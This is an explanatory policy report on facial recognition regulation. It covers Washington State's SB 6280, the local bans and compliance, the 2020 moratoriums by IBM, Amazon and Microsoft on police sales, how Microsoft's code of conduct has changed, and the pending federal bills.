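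Some local governments went further. On June 1, 2021, a month before the state law took effect, King County's council unanimously banned county departments from using facial recognition (Li, *King County, Wash., Bans Government Facial Recognition*). The county includes Seattle and has 2.3 million people. People affected by a violation of the ban can sue and recover their legal fees if they win, according to the county's analysis (Bowman, *Revised Staff Report*, 2021).

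The ban is narrower than it sounds. It does not bind the cities within the county, and the sheriff's office had already said it did not use the technology, as Biometric Update pointed out in *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff country offices*. County officers may use facial recognition evidence about a specific crime if another body produced it without being asked.

The Port of Seattle, which runs the city's airport and seaport, followed in July. Its policy, described in *Port Permanently Bans Facial Recognition, Other Biometrics for Law Enforcement* (2021), bars Port police from using live facial recognition, even when they are helping a federal agency. It also bars mass surveillance, which the Port defines as identifying people without their awareness and active participation. Unlike the state law, both bans cover private businesses on Port property.

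In November, voters in Bellingham banned their city from using facial recognition despite opposition from the city council, according to EPIC's *Bellingham, WA Bans Government Use of Facial Recognition, Predictive Policing Tech* (2021). The ACLU of Washington reports that the measure won 57% of the vote and forbids using unlawfully acquired data as evidence in court. The vote let residents decide whether to accept the technology at all, a choice the ACLU had demanded for marginalized communities when Inslee signed SB 6280.

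### Compliance since July 2021

It is hard to tell how well agencies have complied. There seems to be no statewide list of the agencies that use facial recognition or of the accountability reports they have filed. Local agencies file with their own councils, so a count would require searching city and county websites one by one. For license plate readers, by contrast, the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Registered ALPR Systems* lists the agencies that have registered them and links to their policies, although the office does not verify what they submit.

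State agencies' notices and reports are supposed to appear on a web page run by WaTech, the state's technology agency. The one notice that is easy to find is WaTech's own. In *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents*, Kehoe (2023) announced that the agency might offer facial recognition or voiceprints as an optional way for residents to log in to state services. WaTech had not chosen a product and promised to follow the chapter's accountability and consultation rules if it went ahead.

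There also appear to be no published totals for surveillance warrants, so it is unclear how many Washington judges have issued, if any. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *How and when do I file the Facial Recognition Report with AOC?* tells judges to email their reports to an office that logs them.

What remains is scattered evidence about particular agencies:

- Biometric Update's *ID.me picks up Washington employment benefits contract amid heightened scrutiny* reported that the state's unemployment agency was about to use face checks to verify people applying for benefits, after a pilot in 2021. It is unclear whether the agency went ahead or filed a notice.
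- Spokane County sheriff's deputies bought $150,000 video analysis software whose maker advertises facial recognition. They said they had asked for that feature to be disabled, according to Cascade PBS's *Federal aid supercharging local WA police surveillance tech* (2023).
- Atlas of Surveillance lists a facial recognition program at the Washington State University police, without naming a vendor.
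- The Port of Seattle promised a yearly account of facial recognition at its airport, including any violations, in the Port of Seattle's *How do I know that facial recognition is being used properly*. The first was due in December 2021, but it is not easy to find.

None of this is a confirmed breach of the state law. The clearest known case of misconduct came before the law took effect. In November 2020, a complaint was filed about an officer's use of Clearview AI, a facial recognition program. The Seattle Office of Police Accountability upheld an allegation of unprofessional conduct, and the officer was suspended for one day without pay. So little has been published since then that breaches could easily have gone unnoticed.

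### Private use

SB 6280 places no limits on shops, landlords or employers. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) described a building in downtown Spokane that scans the face of everyone who walks in, and called the technology "virtually unregulated in Washington".

That is close to the truth for security cameras, though two other state laws cover some private uses of biometric data. The state privacy office compared them in training slides from November 2023. The older law requires consent in some cases but allows no private lawsuits. It does not count data generated from photos or video as biometric identifiers, and it exempts businesses from notice and consent when they act for a security purpose, so it would do little to restrict a shop that scans customers to catch thieves.

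The newer law, the My Health My Data Act, is stricter. Despite its name, it covers images of faces from which software can extract a template. It requires customers' opt-in consent and allows them to sue. The slides do not cover how it treats scanning for security, the purpose most likely to interest shop owners.

Washington still has no general consumer privacy law. More than 20 other states have adopted laws modeled on the bill Carlyle introduced in 2019, according to *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (Kaste, 2026). Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, is pushing legislators to try again in the coming session.

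## The halt on sales to police and what followed

SB 6280 allowed police in Washington State to buy facial recognition. Ten weeks after Inslee signed it, Microsoft announced that it would not sell the technology to any US police department. In between, a white police officer in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests against police violence and racism had spread across the country. Civil rights groups worried that police might be using facial recognition to identify the protesters.

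### Three announcements in four days

IBM acted first. On June 8, 2020, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He also opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, as Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. IBM would keep supporting its existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

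Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service, for a year. The company said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass rules. Groups that use the service to find missing children and trafficking victims could continue to use it.

The ACLU had already complained that Microsoft was still free to sell facial recognition to police. On June 11 Smith told a Washington Post online event that the company would not sell it to them "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*. In a written statement quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*, Microsoft also promised a stricter review of any customer wanting to use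 the technology "at scale".

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company stopped | Offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Police use of Rekognition | Sales of its facial recognition technology |
| Customers affected | All new customers | Police | US police departments |
| Duration | No end date | One year | No end date |
| Condition for ending | None given | The year runs out | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

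IBM gave up the most, since it left the general market. Amazon's pause was short, but it applied to use as well as sales, so it could affect police who were already customers. Microsoft's halt could last indefinitely if Congress did nothing. Neither Smith's remarks nor the written statement explained what a law would have to contain to count as grounded in human rights, so Microsoft would decide whether a law qualified.

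Smith said that Microsoft had no US police department as a customer, so the company was giving up only future sales. The decision therefore probably had almost no immediate effect on policing. Smith presented it as consistent with past policy, according to The Hill's *Microsoft will not sell facial recognition tech to police without federal law*.

It is hard to tell how much business Microsoft was turning away. Outsiders could not tell whether it lacked police customers because it had refused them or because few had asked. The company would not tell BuzzFeed News which police departments, if any, had used its software before. An internal committee decided which customers could buy facial recognition, but Microsoft kept the criteria secret and disclosed only a few contracts it had turned down.

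### Federal agencies and the DEA emails

The pledge covered "police departments", which on an ordinary reading left out federal agencies. Whether it covered them was a practical question, because Microsoft had advertised facial recognition to ICE in 2018. The company would not say whether it would sell to federal law enforcement, according to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, and Amazon had not clarified its position either.

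Less than a week after Smith's announcement, the ACLU released emails between Microsoft and the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The ACLU had requested records on face surveillance in January 2019 and sued for them that October, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *DEA and FBI use of face surveillance technology*.

According to BuzzFeed News's account of the emails, in September 2017 a DEA official planned a meeting with the Microsoft group responsible for services such as translation, transcription and facial recognition. The official wanted a pilot project to test video and audio tools. In November DEA staff went to Microsoft's office in Reston, Virginia, for demonstrations. A Microsoft employee's follow-up email listed one demonstration as "Face API: Identify similar faces, develop a face database" and asked about the next step toward a prototype. A year later a Microsoft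 specialist wrote to the agency again to request a meeting.

The ACLU wrote that the DEA had piloted the technology, but BuzzFeed News found it unclear whether anyone had built a prototype. The DEA apparently had not bought the product by November 2018, partly because it had seen the FBI criticized for using facial recognition.

Most of these contacts took place before Smith's first post on regulation. The last approach, in November 2018, came four months after he wrote that Microsoft would take on facial recognition work more slowly, and weeks before he published his legislative proposals. Microsoft broke no promise by making it, since Smith had asked for rules on law enforcement's use of the technology and had never offered to stop selling to federal agencies. But because Microsoft was still seeking a drug enforcement agency's business in late 2018, it needed to explain why its pledge left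 such agencies out. The trade publication Redmond Channel Partner (2020) called Smith's declaration "a bit hollow or misleadingly narrow".

The wording also did not cover police outside the United States. It applied only to Microsoft's own facial recognition, so it did not stop police from renting Microsoft's servers to run another company's software. It was less clear whether a customer could use Microsoft's software to build a product for police, which the company later prohibited.

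### Pressure on Congress or a cheap promise

When he announced the halt, Smith repeated his 2018 argument that voluntary restraint was no substitute for law. He warned that responsible companies should not "cede this market" and said, "We need Congress to act, not just tech companies alone." VentureBeat reported that several smaller companies were still selling facial recognition to police. By Smith's reasoning, the halt could do little to keep the technology from police unless it helped produce a law.

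Lauren Sarkesian of the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, said the three announcements should be a "wake-up call to policymakers". She argued in New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) that the sellers themselves had now acknowledged the civil rights problems. She wanted legislators to halt police use altogether, which went well beyond what Microsoft had proposed.

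Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU, welcomed the companies' action "as little and as late as it may be". He also called on Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that would "legitimize and expand the police use of facial recognition", as Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*. The ACLU was particularly critical of a California bill.

Microsoft's record in Congress gives this view some support. In 2019 Senators Chris Coons and Mike Lee introduced a bill that would have required federal agencies to get a warrant for ongoing surveillance of a target but would not have restricted most other uses. Fred Humphries, who ran Microsoft's US government affairs, joined the senators in praising the bill, according to Reason's *Senators Introduce Bill To Limit Facial Recognition Technology*. The bill closely followed Smith's 2018 proposal on police tracking.

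Cagle was right that the halt cost Microsoft little at the time, and the company clearly preferred conditions to a ban. But this does not show that Microsoft designed the halt to obtain a weak federal law. If it did, the plan failed, because Congress passed no law, permissive or strict. Advocates who had hoped the halt would create pressure were also disappointed. Microsoft's commitment had no end date, and it may have cost the company more over time as police bought from other suppliers.

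### From a promise to contract terms

Microsoft later added the halt to its rules for customers. In June 2022, it began requiring new customers to apply for approval before using facial recognition in Face API and two other products, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Existing customers had until June 30, 2023, to get approval. Software that only detects whether a picture contains a face remained available to everyone.

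Microsoft also withdrew general access to features that claimed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age, citing the risk of discrimination and the lack of agreement on what emotions are. Buolamwini and Gebru had found large differences in error rates for gender classification in *Gender Shades*. The company kept such features for some accessibility tools, including its app Seeing AI.

The 2022 announcement did not mention police, but the approval system gave Microsoft a way to enforce the halt, because it could now ask customers who they were and what they planned to do. Microsoft dates the ban to June 11, 2020 on its access page and applies it to use "by or for" US police departments. The word "for" extends the ban to companies that build products for police on top of Microsoft's software.

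In May 2024 the company added a similar ban to the terms of its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. These models can interpret pictures, so someone might try to identify people with them. The new terms mostly spelled out what police were already not allowed to do. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* presents the change as a new limit but notes that the earlier terms had forbidden all users to identify people by their faces. The new terms also specifically barred police anywhere in the world from using live facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

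Microsoft merged its separate codes of conduct in February 2025, and the wording on police became narrower. A September 2024 version of the *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* barred use by or for "a police department in the United States". The April 2025 version of the merged code, the Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, bars facial recognition by or for "a state or local police department". The new wording makes clear that this ban does not cover the FBI or the DEA, which were never police departments in the usual sense. The code's list of revisions does not mention the change.

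The rule on consent also seems to have become looser. The older code prohibited identifying people without their valid consent. Read literally, that would rule out most searches for suspects. The merged code requires only the consent that the law demands. A federal agency or a foreign police force could therefore apply to compare a suspect's photo with a gallery, and Microsoft would decide whether to allow it. It is not publicly known whether any such agency has approval.

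Microsoft's own terms are stricter on live surveillance than the law it supported. Both codes prohibit ongoing surveillance, real-time or near real-time identification and persistent tracking without the person's consent, while SB 6280 requires a warrant for the same three categories. Police can get a warrant without telling a suspect, but they can hardly ask the suspect for consent.

In August 2026, Microsoft's terms for preview products still referred to the special access conditions, and the company does not appear to have lifted the ban on sales to US police. But only Microsoft can enforce its code of conduct, and it can revise the code whenever it likes. It quietly added the words "state or local", which is a small example of why Smith had wanted the rules in a law.

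### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered several such laws. In June 2020 a Democratic police reform bill included limits on federal facial recognition and a ban on using it with police body cameras (Michigan Public, 2020). Later that month a group of Democrats announced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which they linked to the companies' pledges (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation*, 2020). Sponsors reintroduced the bill in June 2021 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation to Ban the Use*, 2021). That version died in committee, according to Gizmodo, and they introduced the bill again in March 2023.

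By 2026 much of the debate concerned immigration enforcement, which Microsoft's pledge had not addressed. ICE has reportedly been using Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that lets agents photograph someone's face and send the picture to a government system for a one-to-many search. ICE keeps each photo for 15 years and does not have to let people opt out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). There is no sign that Microsoft supplies the app.

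In February 2026 four Democrats introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from acquiring or using facial recognition and require the deletion of data already collected. The bill would also let individuals and state attorneys general seek civil penalties (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

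On September 25, 2026, Jayapal's office announced the reintroduction of the broader moratorium in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would bar federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical characteristics until Congress passed a law allowing it. Some federal grants to state and local governments, including police grants, would depend on their adopting similar bans. Courts could not admit information that agencies had collected in violation of the law, and people whose data an agency had used unlawfully could sue, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). SB 6280 contains neither of these two protections.

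A less drastic bill, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025, would let police keep using the technology under conditions. According to its text on congress.wiki, police would normally need a court order to search photo databases, for example to identify someone in a still from a shop's camera. The Congressional Research Service notes that police agencies would also have to submit their systems to annual accuracy and bias tests by NIST.

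None of these bills has become law, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal statute on facial recognition. The Congressional Research Service lists leaving the matter to the states among Congress's options. The 2025 bill could give Microsoft grounds under its pledge to start selling to police, if the company judged the bill's protections strong enough. The moratorium would also be a national law, and its sponsors defend it on civil rights grounds, but it would close the federal market and push states and cities to close theirs.
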